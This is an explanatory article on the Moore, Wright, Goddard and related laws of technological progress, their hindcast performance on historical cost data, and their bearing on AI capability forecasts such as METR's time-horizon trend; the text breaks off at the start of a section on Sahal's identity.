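# Testing laws of technological progress on historical data, and what the results mean for AI forecasts

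## The rival laws of technological progress and how AI forecasts use them

Many technologies get cheaper or better at a rate that holds fairly steady for years or decades. Engineers noticed this in aircraft factories before the Second World War and in microchips in the 1960s, and researchers have since proposed several equations to describe it. Each equation relates a technology's unit cost (the cost of making one unit, adjusted for inflation) to a quantity such as the years elapsed or the total number of units made. Researchers call these equations laws, but they describe patterns in data and don't follow from physics.

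The two best-known laws of technological progress are Moore's law and Wright's law. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, a technology's unit cost falls, or its performance rises, by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. Researchers often call that total "experience".

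Forecasts about AI often extend a past trend in one of three quantities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a family of "compute-centric" forecasting models that project trends in processing power, hardware investment and training capacity. Their central estimates put the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better, in the 2030s.

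### A forecast from a straight line

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a forecast of this kind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed skilled people on software tasks that took from one second to 30 hours, and ran AI models on the same tasks to estimate each model's time horizon. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Across all the models, the time horizon doubled roughly every 207 days. Extending that trend, they projected that AI would reach a time horizon of more than a month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

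On an ordinary graph this history is hard to read. The figure for o3 is 3,300 times the figure for GPT-2, so every early model sits flat against the bottom. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios: the step from two seconds to four is as tall as the step from one hour to two. Anything that grows by a constant percentage becomes a straight line on such a scale, with the equation

$$\log y_t = a + bt$$

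where $y_t$ is the quantity, $t$ is time in years, $a$ sets the height of the line and $b$ its slope. The doubling time, or how long the quantity takes to double at its current rate, is $\log 2 / b$. A doubling time of 207 days works out at a factor of about 3.4 a year.

Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours is a 91-fold increase, or about six and a half doublings. At 207 days per doubling, that takes 3.7 years, so the forecast, counting from o3's release, is the end of 2028.

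The error bars on a trend fitted to past data can be mistaken for error bars on a forecast. Kwa and colleagues give their doubling time a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated it by resampling their tasks and test runs, so it shows how much the slope might have differed with another sample of tasks. It doesn't cover the chance that the trend itself changes after 2025, which they name as a separate concern.

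Coal-fired electricity shows how badly extrapolating a long trend can fail. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) compiled costs for American coal plants from 1882 onward in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*. The cost of building a plant, per kilowatt of capacity, fell from 1902 to 1970, so a forecaster in 1970 could have extrapolated from almost seventy years of decline. Construction costs then rose for two decades, at least partly because of pollution controls, before levelling off.

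Researchers test whether a law can forecast, rather than just fit past data, by running hindcasts, which are forecasts made with only the data available at some past date and then scored against what happened. The gap between forecast and outcome is the out-of-sample error. AI offers little material for such tests so far, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. Older technologies offer much more. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) hindcast six laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law performed best, with Moore's law close behind. Those six laws make a convenient list of rivals. Researchers in a programme at INET Oxford, the economics institute where much of this work is now done, also plan to study AI performance and adoption.

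### Moore's law and the passing of time

Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, set out the original law, which was about chips, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). He looked for the number of components per chip that would minimize the cost of each component. Adding components spreads the cost of the chip's package over more of them, but beyond some number, so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. The lowest-cost number in 1965 was about 50, and it had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason why this should not continue for at least ten years, which meant 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

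Moore had little evidence for his forecast. According to the Computer History Museum, he had drawn a line through five points, covering 1959 to 1964. From these he predicted ten more doublings, an increase by a factor of about a thousand. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years, according to the museum's biography of him.

The 1965 article also contained a forecast of cost: by 1970 a component would cost a tenth as much to make. That is a fall of 37% a year, and the generalised law keeps this part of the idea and applies it to any technology:

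$$y_t = B e^{-mt}$$

Here $y_t$ is unit cost in year $t$, $B$ is the initial cost and $m$ is the rate of decline. Cost falls by the same fraction, $1 - e^{-m}$, each year.

The formula includes nothing that people control, such as research spending, so Nagy and colleagues point out that it implies progress is inexorable. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, since chips would not have improved if engineers had stopped working on them. A milder reading is that time stands in for whatever builds up steadily along with it, such as research elsewhere in the economy. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of a wartime bomber factory, suggests the phrase "learning by thinking" for progress that comes with elapsed time and does not depend on production. Moore's own forecast, unlike the law named after him, was conditional. He expected the cheapest chip of 1970 to hold about 1,000 components,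 provided that manufacturers could produce such chips in moderate quantities.

### Wright's law and experience

Theodore Wright was director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. In 1936 he published graphs of the cost of airplanes against their place in the production sequence. They did not cover many airplanes: Mishina reports that one series stopped short of 150 and another short of 40. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lay close to a straight line. The formula is

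$$y_t = B x_t^{-w}$$

where $x_t$ is experience up to year $t$ and $w$ measures how strongly cost responds to it. Doubling $x_t$ always multiplies cost by $2^{-w}$, whether the doubling runs from 10 units to 20 or from a million to two million. The percentage that comes off, $1 - 2^{-w}$, is the learning rate per doubling.

Boeing's B-17 bomber is a good example because one factory in Seattle built nearly all of the B-17s Boeing made. The five delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each, and by August 1944 the average had fallen to 15,316. Mishina fits Wright's formula to the monthly data and gets $w = 0.472$, a learning rate of 27.9%, but warns that this standard estimate is biased because its errors come in runs rather than at random. For solar panels, Clancy, who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, gives a learning rate of 20%.

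Some cost analysts apply the same formula to the average cost of all units so far and others to the cost of the latest unit, which gives different numbers. *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's cost-estimating guidance, works through the averaging version. If the first 10 units cost 100 dollars each on average and the learning rate is 10%, the first 20 average 90 dollars and the first 40 average 81. Analysts in this tradition usually quote the percentage of cost that remains after a doubling, so they would call this a 90% slope.

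The usual explanation for Wright's law is learning by doing, in which people get better at making something as they make more of it. Wright's list of causes was broader. Workers became more proficient and dealt with fewer disruptive changes, but the factory could also spread the time spent setting up machines over more airplanes, and better tooling let it hire less skilled workers. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright took care not to call the result a learning curve. In Thompson's reading, only one of Wright's explanations is clearly about an organisation learning, and the others fit just as well with economies of scale, in which larger operations have lower unit costs.

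The claim also broadened over time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe Wright's conjecture as covering a given model of airplane made in a given plant. By 1968 the Boston Consulting Group was selling strategy advice based on an "experience curve" in which all costs fell 20–30% at each doubling. The firm's founder said this decline "goes on in time without limit". Hindcasts of Wright's law generally use this broader version, applied to whole industries rather than single factories.

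Nagy and colleagues also test a lagged version of Wright's law, in which each year's cost depends on how much the industry had produced in total by the end of the previous year.

### Annual production and the mixed laws

Charles Goddard of Bell Labs thought that cumulative production was the wrong thing to count. Goddard (1982), in *Debunking the Learning Curve*, argued from data on American integrated circuits that unit cost depends on annual production:

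$$y_t = B q_t^{-s}$$

where $q_t$ is the number of units made in year $t$ and $s$ plays the part that $w$ plays in Wright's law. The assumed driver is economies of scale. Growing demand pays for more machinery and larger batches, and without growth, Goddard wrote, both are "seriously curtailed". Goddard had no quarrel with the learning curve as a description. The complaint was that cumulative production rolls annual production and time into one number and so hides which of them matters.

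In Adam Smith's pin factory, the classic example of economies of scale, ten workers who divided the job made 48,000 pins a day, while each working alone could not have made 20. Mishina finds that Smith's reasons for this (dexterity, less time lost between tasks, better machines) match Wright's reasons for cheaper airplanes almost point for point. So Wright's law and Goddard's law have much the same causes, but Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production and Goddard's relates it to the rate of production. The difference matters most when the rate stops growing, because cumulative production keeps rising as long as the factory makes anything.

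Two further laws combine these ingredients. One uses annual production together with earlier cumulative production, and Nagy and colleagues credit it to Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000). Their paper, *What's Experience Got to Do With It*, studied 221 specialty chemicals from one large American company, using its detailed records on cost and research. Costs tracked production most closely for products that the company had singled out for particular efforts, above all research into the manufacturing process. Production experience generally neither prompted nor guided that research. Expected sales linked production to research, because a chemical that had sold a lot would probably go on selling a lot, so research to make it cheaper was worth paying for. On this account, cumulative production predicts cost because it predicts which products managers will spend money on improving.

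The other mixed law, from the economist William Nordhaus, attributes some progress to the passage of time, regardless of how much the industry makes, and the rest to experience gained through production. Moore's law and Wright's law are both special cases of it, so it can always fit the past at least as well as either of them, but it doesn't necessarily forecast better.

| Law | Unit cost in year $t$ | Assumed driver |
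|---|---|---|
| Moore | $B e^{-mt}$ | Passing time |
| Wright | $B x_t^{-w}$ | Experience |
| Lagged Wright | $B (x_t - q_t)^{-w}$ | Experience up to the end of last year |
| Goddard | $B q_t^{-s}$ | Annual production (economies of scale) |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | $B q_t^{-s} (x_t - q_t)^{-w}$ | Annual production and earlier experience |
| Nordhaus | $B e^{-mt} x_t^{-w}$ | Time and experience |

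### What a dated forecast needs

The laws in that table predict cost from different variables. Moore's law uses the date, Wright's law uses cumulative production, and Goddard's law uses annual production. Moore's law can therefore forecast the price of solar panels in 2035 directly. Wright's law first requires a forecast of how many panels the world will have made by 2035, and any error in that forecast carries through to the price. At a learning rate of 20%, overestimating cumulative production by a factor of two makes the cost forecast 20% too low.

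An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an industry makes 1,000 sensors in year 0, and its annual production has long doubled every year. Experience, the total number made so far, is then about 2,000 (1,000 this year, 500 last year, 250 the year before and so on), and it has also doubled every year. A sensor costs 100 dollars in year 0, and the cost has fallen by 20% each year. All three laws fit these data perfectly. Moore's law gives a 20% fall in cost per year, Wright's law gives 20% per doubling of experience, and Goddard's law gives 20% per doubling of annual production.

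If production goes on doubling every year, all three forecasters also agree about the future: a sensor will cost 11 dollars in year 10. BCG, as the Boston Consulting Group now styles itself, made the same observation in its early writing on the experience curve. When experience grows by a constant percentage each year, every year has about the same percentage effect on cost, which is Moore's law. (The general algebra goes back to Devendra Sahal.)

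Now suppose that production stops growing after year 0 and stays at 1,000 sensors a year. The forecasts part at once.

| Year | Experience | Moore (dollars) | Wright (dollars) | Goddard (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 80 | 88 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 64 | 80 | 100 |
| 5 | 7,000 | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| 10 | 12,000 | 11 | 56 | 100 |

Under Moore's law the freeze makes no difference. Under Goddard's law progress stops immediately, because annual production no longer changes. Under Wright's law progress continues but slows, because each doubling of experience takes longer than the one before. The first takes two years and the next takes four. If production fell by half instead, to 500 a year, the forecasts for year 10 would be 11 dollars under Moore's law, 67 under Wright's and 125 under Goddard's, which means sensors would become more expensive under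 Goddard's law.

The variants' forecasts also differ. With production frozen at 1,000 a year, lagged Wright gives 46 dollars in year 10, because it starts from a smaller stock of experience, which therefore doubles more times. A Nordhaus forecaster who attributes the past decline equally to time and experience gets 25 dollars. Any other split would have fitted the sensor's past equally well but given a different forecast.

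Forecasts about AI differ in the same way. The trend that Kwa and colleagues fitted is a Moore-type law, because a model's release date is its only input. If AI companies stopped increasing their training compute tomorrow, the extrapolated line would not change, like the Moore column in the table. Compute-centric models are closer in structure to Wright's law, since they tie progress to an input and then need a forecast of that input. They can account for a freeze in spending, but errors can come from both the input forecast and the assumed link between input and progress.

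### Ceilings and accelerations

All six laws give a steady exponential if production grows steadily. The two main alternatives are growth that runs into a ceiling and growth that speeds up.

A curve with a ceiling is usually S-shaped, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, names the logistic and Gompertz curves as the forms that forecasters use most. The logistic curve is

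$$Y_t = \frac{L}{1 + a e^{-bt}}$$

where $Y_t$ is performance, $L$ is the ceiling, and $a$ and $b$ set the curve's position and steepness. Early on, $a e^{-bt}$ is much larger than 1, so the formula is very nearly $(L/a)\,e^{bt}$. This is a plain exponential in which the ceiling appears only as part of the ratio $L/a$. A high ceiling with a large $a$ gives the same early curve as a low ceiling with a small one, so early data say almost nothing about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

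Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. After five years it reaches 32 with no ceiling and 31 with a ceiling of 1,000, a 3% difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. After ten years the figures are 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen they are about 33,000 and 970. LessWrong's *Technological forecasting* page adds that every real-world exponential eventually stops, which is surely right but doesn't help predict when.

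Knowledge from outside the data can sometimes supply the ceiling. The earliest coal plants turned less than 3% of the energy in their fuel into electricity. The American average rose more than tenfold over about 80 years, then stayed at 32–34% for half a century. McNerney and colleagues explain that the steam cycles in use allowed about 46%, and that losses in boilers, turbines and generators took away roughly three tenths of that, leaving 32%. Even this ceiling was partly economic, since European and Japanese plants continued to improve. Scores on AI tests have an obvious ceiling at 100%, and Kwa and colleagues proposed the time horizon partly because scores on individual tests reached it so quickly. A time horizon has no built-in maximum, so forecasters can't use its definition to work out where the trend must flatten.

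S-curves are a more natural choice for adoption, because a market has a limited size, but the uncertainty is still wide. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) presents a tested method for forecasting technologies that follow S-curves. Its 90% range for the electricity that solar panels will supply in 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16. Wagenvoort's doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), also identifies biases in the standard ways of estimating these curves.

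Growth faster than exponential bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale, because the doubling time keeps shrinking. Lafond's survey *Forecasting Technological Progress* cites a 2011 paper by Nagy and co-workers on "superexponential" trends in information technology. In one simple version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 207 days, infinitely many doublings would fit into 2,070 days, less than six years. No real quantity can double infinitely many times, so a forecaster who uses such a curve has to say what will interrupt it.

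The trend in the METR data may be bending upward. The time horizon of o3 lies above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain ($p = 0.006$), and a fit to models from 2024 alone gives a doubling time of 143 days. A doubling time that keeps shrinking could produce this pattern, but so could a single drop to a shorter, constant doubling time. Starting from o3, a constant doubling time of 143 days would bring the time horizon to 167 hours in late 2027, about a year earlier than the 207-day trend, and a doubling time that kept shrinking from 143 days would bring it there sooner still.

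## Which law forecast past technologies best

All three laws in the sensor example fitted the past data perfectly but gave different forecasts for year 10. Since fit alone can't show which law to trust, researchers test the laws with hindcasts.

### How a hindcast works

To test a law, researchers pick a past year, such as 1980, and fit the law to the data up to that year. They use it to forecast the cost in every later year on record and compare each forecast with the actual cost. Then they move the starting point to 1981, refit the law with the extra year of data, and forecast again, repeating this for each year until the data ends.

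Each comparison gives a log error, which is the logarithm of the actual cost minus the logarithm of the forecast. If the forecast was $50, an actual cost of $40 gives a base-10 log error of −0.097, and an actual cost of $62.50 gives +0.097. The second miss is larger in dollars, but both forecasts were off by a factor of 1.25. Using ratios lets researchers pool errors for memory chips, which get cheaper very fast, with errors for beer, which gets cheaper slowly.

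A long record produces far more forecast errors than a short one. If the first forecast needs five years of data, a 10-year record gives 15 errors and a 39-year record gives 595. But those 595 errors provide much less evidence than 595 separate tests would. A forecast for 1990 made in 1980 uses nearly all the same data as one made in 1981, and both are compared with the same outcome.

A law can easily be made to fit past data closely, so a close fit is little evidence that it will forecast well. Suppose a product costs 100, 85, 78 and 64 dollars in four successive years. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable constants, passes through all four points exactly, but it forecasts a cost of 28 dollars in year 5 and minus 45 dollars in year 6. A steady percentage decline from 100 to 64 misses the third point by 4 dollars, but its forecasts of 55 and 48 dollars are far more believable. The cubic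 fits every wobble in the data as if it were part of the trend. Statisticians call this overfitting, and the risk grows with the number of constants a law has relative to the data available to fit them.

### Six laws on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues assembled the Performance Curve Database to compare the laws. It covers 62 technologies in four groups (chemicals, hardware, energy and other), with 10 to 39 years of annual data on each. They included a technology only if it had at least ten years of unbroken data on both production and cost or price, and if its unit of output stayed the same throughout. METR's series of AI time horizons starts in 2019, so it would still be too short to include.

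The study fitted all six laws by ordinary least squares, which picks the constants that minimise the sum of squared differences between a law's predictions and the logarithms of the actual costs. The Nordhaus law, which attributes progress partly to time and partly to experience, was ruled out early because it fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on years not used in the fitting.

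In the sensor industry, for example, experience doubled every year while cost fell by 20% a year. Because time and experience increased together, small fluctuations in the data determine how a fit of the Nordhaus law divides that fall between them. One possible result is that time raises cost by 30% a year while each doubling of experience cuts it by 38.5%. Together these give the correct 20% fall (1.30 × 0.615 = 0.80), so the fit looks excellent. But if experience starts to take two years to double, this version of the Nordhaus law forecasts that cost will rise by 2% a year, while Wright's law forecasts a fall of 11% a year and Moore's law a fall of 20%.

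The other five laws produced 37,745 errors between them, or 7,549 each. Errors grow with the forecast horizon, so a plain average would mostly reflect how many long-range forecasts happened to be in the pile. Nagy and colleagues therefore modelled the growth directly:

$$\sqrt{|e|} = \alpha + \beta h$$

where $e$ is the log error, $h$ is the forecast horizon in years, $\alpha$ is the intercept and $\beta$ is the slope. They chose the square root because, among the powers they compared, it let a straight line describe the errors best. Each law gets its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Each technology also gets an adjustment to both, because some technologies are harder to forecast than others under any law. Estimating a separate line for every pairing of law and technology would have taken 620 constants. By treating the technologies' adjustments as draws from a single bell-shaped distribution, they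 needed only 16.

Across the five laws, the intercepts fell between 0.16 and 0.19 and the slopes between 0.024 and 0.028. Squaring the right-hand side gives the error in base-10 logs, and raising 10 to that power turns it into a ratio. With an intercept of 0.17 and a slope of 0.025, the right-hand side at ten years is $0.17 + 0.025 \times 10 = 0.42$. Its square is 0.176, so the ratio is $10^{0.176}$, or about 1.5. The table also gives the results for the smallest and largest values in the reported ranges.

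| Forecast horizon | Smallest values | Typical values | Largest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| 5 years | 20% | 22% | 29% |
| 10 years | factor of 1.4 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.7 |
| 20 years | factor of 2.6 | factor of 2.8 | factor of 3.7 |

These are typical misses, and the average is somewhat larger because a few big errors raise it. The abstract's "typical rate of 2.5% per year" for error growth is the yearly rise in the square root of the log error, so it doesn't mean that a ten-year forecast will be off by 25%.

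The error is about 7% even when $h$ is zero, because a fitted line need not pass through the latest observed cost. If solar panels have just cost more than the fitted line predicts for two years, the forecast for next year drops abruptly back to the line. Forecasters can avoid this by starting from the latest cost and applying the average yearly change, as Farmer and Lafond (2015) later did for Moore's law on 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* Nagy and colleagues kept the fitted line because researchers had traditionally stated the laws that way, and they found that its errors were more stable.

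### The ranking

Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law, which uses annual production, did worst at short range because its forecast error had a significantly higher intercept than that of any other law. The law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, which uses both annual production and earlier experience, did worst at long range because its error had a significantly steeper slope than that of Wright's law, the lagged version of Wright's law, or Goddard's law. Nagy and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since it has one more constant than those three laws.

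The evidence that Wright's law forecasts better than Moore's is weak. Errors grew faster with the forecast horizon under Moore's law, but the difference was only borderline significant at the 5% level. Nagy and colleagues suspect that Moore's law would fall further behind over longer periods, partly because information technologies have improved at an accelerating rate over long spans. A later test from the same research programme, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better. Its lead looked largest at the longest forecast horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, because production has usually grown at a steady percentage rate.

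Goddard's poor showing at short range has more than one possible explanation. Nagy and colleagues take it as a sign that producers learn from experience, over and above any economies of scale. But annual production also fluctuates from year to year, while a running total grows smoothly. When production falls in a recession, Goddard's law forecasts a rise in cost, while the forecast from Wright's law barely changes. That alone could make Goddard's short-range forecasts worse, even if producers learned nothing from experience.

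Forecast error depended much more on the technology than on the law. The technologies' adjustments to the intercept ranged from about −0.10 to 0.17, nine times the spread between the laws, and their adjustments to the slope spread about eight times as widely as the laws' slopes. At ten years, switching from the best to the worst combination of the laws' intercepts and slopes raises the typical miss from a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. Moving only the intercept across the technologies' range raises it from a factor of 1.27 to 2.2.

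Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Solar power was harder than average. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. That is an error factor of two at 11 years, compared with about 1.6 for the average technology. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. A forecaster would therefore do better to work out how erratic the particular technology has been than to spend the same effort choosing between Wright's law and Moore's law.

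### A one-sided result for experience

In an earlier study, *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve*, Alberth (2008) reached a very different conclusion. Alberth judged forecasts based on experience, measured as cumulative capacity, "vastly superior" to those based on time.

The working-paper version, *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007), tests forecasts based on experience for 12 technologies, ranging from gas turbines and solar panels to the Ford Model T. Alberth fitted Wright's law to the first two data points of each series, forecast the price after one to six further doublings of experience, then added a data point and repeated the process. This gave up to 130 forecasts one doubling ahead, which typically took two to six years. The log errors at one doubling centred on zero and stayed reasonably symmetric at three doublings, or roughly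 six to twelve years.

A forecast that is unbiased for the logarithm of price can still underestimate the average price. Suppose a law forecasts 100 dollars, and the actual price is equally likely to be half that or double. The log errors cancel out, but the average actual price is 125 dollars. Alberth therefore warns that experience curves overstate, on average, how much buyers will save.

The individual cases are less encouraging than the pooled result. For electricity from combined-cycle gas plants, Alberth's forecasts two doublings ahead (eight or nine years) were between 18% below and 10% above the actual cost. But the cost fell only from 4.3 to 3.37 cents per kilowatt-hour over the whole 16 years, so a forecast of no change might have done about as well. For Brazilian ethanol, forecasts generally got worse as more data came in, because the price was falling faster with each doubling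 than it had earlier. Alberth also tried to forecast how much extra money buyers would spend on ethanol before it matched the price of petrol. Those forecasts were off by more than a factor of ten until buyers had spent about 70% of the money.

Giving recent years more weight improved forecasts for ethanol and solar panels, where the learning rate drifted, but worsened them for gas plants. Across all the technologies, it reduced bias but increased the spread of the errors.

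Experience forecast costs much better than time did here, whereas Nagy and colleagues found almost no difference between the two. Time can do this much worse only where experience grows at an uneven rate, as it always does when the count starts from zero. Suppose a new industry makes one unit in its first year and raises output by 20% a year. Its experience, measured as cumulative output, grows by 120% in the second year, by 39% in the fifth and eventually by 20% a year. If every doubling of experience cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by 22% in the second year, 10% in the fifth and about 6% a year in the long run. A time trend fitted to the first few years will therefore be far too steep.

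This start-up effect may explain part of Alberth's result, since the forecasts begin after only two data points. The small sample may explain more. Only four technologies had enough data for forecasts six doublings ahead, and memory chips alone went through more than 20 doublings, so a few fast-growing products could have determined which law forecast best.

### A test on solar installation costs

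In November 2026, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, published a contest in which the laws were tied again. They tested forecasts of what a solar plant costs apart from its panels, including other equipment, installation and permits, with data from 42 countries. There were four competing models:

- Wright's law driven by the world's total solar capacity, with one forecast for all countries
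- Wright's law driven by each country's own capacity, with a shared learning rate
- Moore's law for each country, with a shared rate of decline
- Wright's law driven by each country's own capacity, with a separate learning rate for each country

They fitted each model to every five-year stretch of data and forecast the years that followed. The first three models were about equally accurate, and the one with separate learning rates was noticeably worse. Solar capacity had grown roughly exponentially nearly everywhere, so the date, a country's own capacity and the world's capacity all carried nearly the same information. Five years of noisy national prices were too little data to estimate a separate learning rate.

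Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that a separate rate for each country starts to work better than a shared rate once the country has about 15 data points. In every country with that much data, the shared rate lay within the uncertainty around the country's own rate, so choosing between them made little difference.

The test uses 42 national series, but they rise and fall together so closely that they contain about as much information as five independent ones. Standard significance tests reject the model with separate rates at the 99% level, but those tests assume independent errors. Baumgärtner and Farmer chose the global version of Wright's law partly because national costs should drift apart over time if each country learned only from its own panels, and the data don't show this.

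Baumgärtner and Farmer nevertheless used Moore's law for their main forecast, because it needs no scenario for future production. Moore's law puts the cost of solar electricity in 2050 at about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour. Wright's law gives 12 to 15 dollars under plausible scenarios, because solar and wind can't keep growing at current rates for long. At those rates they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. The two laws forecast past data about equally well but differ here by a factor of more than 1.5, which Baumgärtner and Farmer consider small next to the overall uncertainty.

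The choice of what to apply a law to can matter more than the choice of law. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm haven't fallen in decades. Forecasting the two parts separately gives a floor of about 35 dollars per megawatt-hour for the cost of wind power, which a single trend line through the total would miss. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, reports that different defensible ways of dividing up the costs, or of deciding which regions learn from each other, gave materially different forecasts even with the same learning rate.

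### Experts and S-curves

Wright's and Moore's laws both forecast costs better than experts did in a test on six energy technologies. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, chose technologies for which researchers had collected experts' forecasts in earlier years. They generated forecasts from both laws as of various past dates, then compared the laws' and the experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The laws' forecast ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer. Experts also tend to be overconfident, and their forecasts for 2030 generally had narrower ranges than the models' forecasts.

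But nearly all the forecasts, from models and experts alike, were too pessimistic about progress. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six technologies were not independent tests, because the same shift pushed all their costs below the forecasts. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the researchers also warn that the study covers one period and a set of correlated technologies. A 2004 comparison by Schaeffer, cited by Alberth, found the opposite bias, with engineers' cost forecasts always far too optimistic. The direction of experts' bias may therefore change from one decade to the next.

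Experts might still help where there is too little data to fit any law. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method by Sievert and co-workers. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each project needs customising, and then looked up how fast the costs of similar technologies had fallen. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. This is weaker evidence than a true hindcast, because the check came after the fact and the experts may have known how those technologies had turned out.

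None of these comparisons included S-curves, which level off at a ceiling. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) tested them against ARIMA, a standard statistical method that forecasts a series from its own recent values and recent forecast errors. The study used monthly counts of papers in 148 research fields on the online archive arXiv. It fitted both methods to the first third of each record, then to the first two thirds, and forecast the next three years each time.

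The median error was 36% for S-curves and 38% for ARIMA, but the mean error was 985% for S-curves and 50% for ARIMA. Most S-curve forecasts were reasonable, and a few extreme errors raised the mean. An S-curve must include a period of rapid growth. In a field that had not yet taken off, the fitting procedure placed the start of that period at the very end of the data, where it slightly improved the fit, and then forecast a surge in papers that never happened. The researchers had tuned the procedure to fit the past as closely as possible, so it overfit the data, as the cubic curve did.

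S-curves did better when fitted to more of the record. In a smaller group of fields that the researchers set aside for testing, S-curves fitted to the first two thirds of the record had a mean error of 35%, against 50% for ARIMA. Glavackij and colleagues still recommend ARIMA, because forecasts are most useful early on. They also trained a neural network on many fields at once. It had the lowest mean error over the whole test group (42%, against 55% for ARIMA), though its median error was only about one percentage point lower.

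Paper counts measure research activity, which can shrink or stall in ways that unit costs seldom do. The result is a good reason to distrust S-curves fitted to young technologies, but it doesn't show how such curves would rank against Wright's or Moore's law in forecasting costs.

### Weak points in the sample

Nagy and colleagues took every series they could find that met their conditions. This is a sensible way to build a large database, but it doesn't produce a random sample of technologies, because companies and statistical offices rarely keep ten unbroken years of price and production data on products that failed. Alberth deliberately chose technologies that were still growing and admits that all 12 had enjoyed some success. Someone forecasting a young technology today doesn't know whether it will succeed, and so should probably expect larger errors than the historical ones.

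The selection of technologies also affects how the two laws compare. Forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws differ most when production stalls or falls, as in the frozen sensor industry. Technologies in the Performance Curve Database rarely had large falls in annual production, and Nagy and colleagues say they had too few cases of non-exponential growth to tell the laws apart. The near tie therefore applies to technologies whose production grew steadily, and it gives little guidance on which law would forecast better in a slump.

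The same shock can also affect several series. Four of Alberth's 12 series are for petrochemical products. All four come from a single 1984 study and end in 1972, the year before oil prices soared. A few more years of data could have made every law look worse on all four at once. The error model of Nagy and colleagues allows for correlation between errors within a technology's record but treats different technologies as independent, so a jump in the oil price that worsened the forecasts for many chemicals would count as many separate pieces of evidence.

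The measurements are rough. A transistor in a modern chip performs very differently from a stand-alone transistor of the 1960s, yet both count as one unit. Many series also record prices instead of costs, because companies seldom publish their costs. A company with little competition can keep its price high for years while its costs fall, then cut the price sharply when rivals arrive, and the sudden cut counts as a forecasting error in a hindcast. Nagy and colleagues hope that such problems average out across many technologies. That should work for random mistakes, but it can't correct for the absence of failed technologies from the data.

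Wright's law also had an advantage in the hindcasts because they used actual production figures for the forecast years, which a real forecaster would not have. For their own solar forecast, Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law, which doesn't require production figures.

A rough calculation suggests that having to forecast production could easily erase Wright's lead. Suppose Moore's slope exceeds Wright's by 0.002, half the spread among the five laws. The typical ten-year miss is then a factor of 1.56 for Moore and 1.50 for Wright. If errors in forecasting production are independent of the law's other errors, and the learning rate is 20%, Wright's advantage disappears once the forecast of experience is off by a factor of about 1.8. Expecting experience to grow at 30% a year when it actually grows at 23% produces an error that large over ten years. Real forecasters have made larger errors,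 and Alberth reports that some published experience-curve forecasts missed partly because they assumed that recent growth, sometimes as high as 50% a year, would continue.

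## Why time and cumulative production predict almost equally well

Production of most technologies on record has grown by a fairly steady percentage each year. This makes Wright's law and Moore's law give nearly the same forecasts, whichever of them correctly describes what drives progress.

### Sahal's identity

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws turn into each other when experience grows exponentially. Suppose that unit cost falls at rate $m$, as under Moore's law, and that experience grows at rate $r$ from a starting level $A$:

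$$y_t = B e^{-mt}, \qquad x_t = A e^{rt}$$

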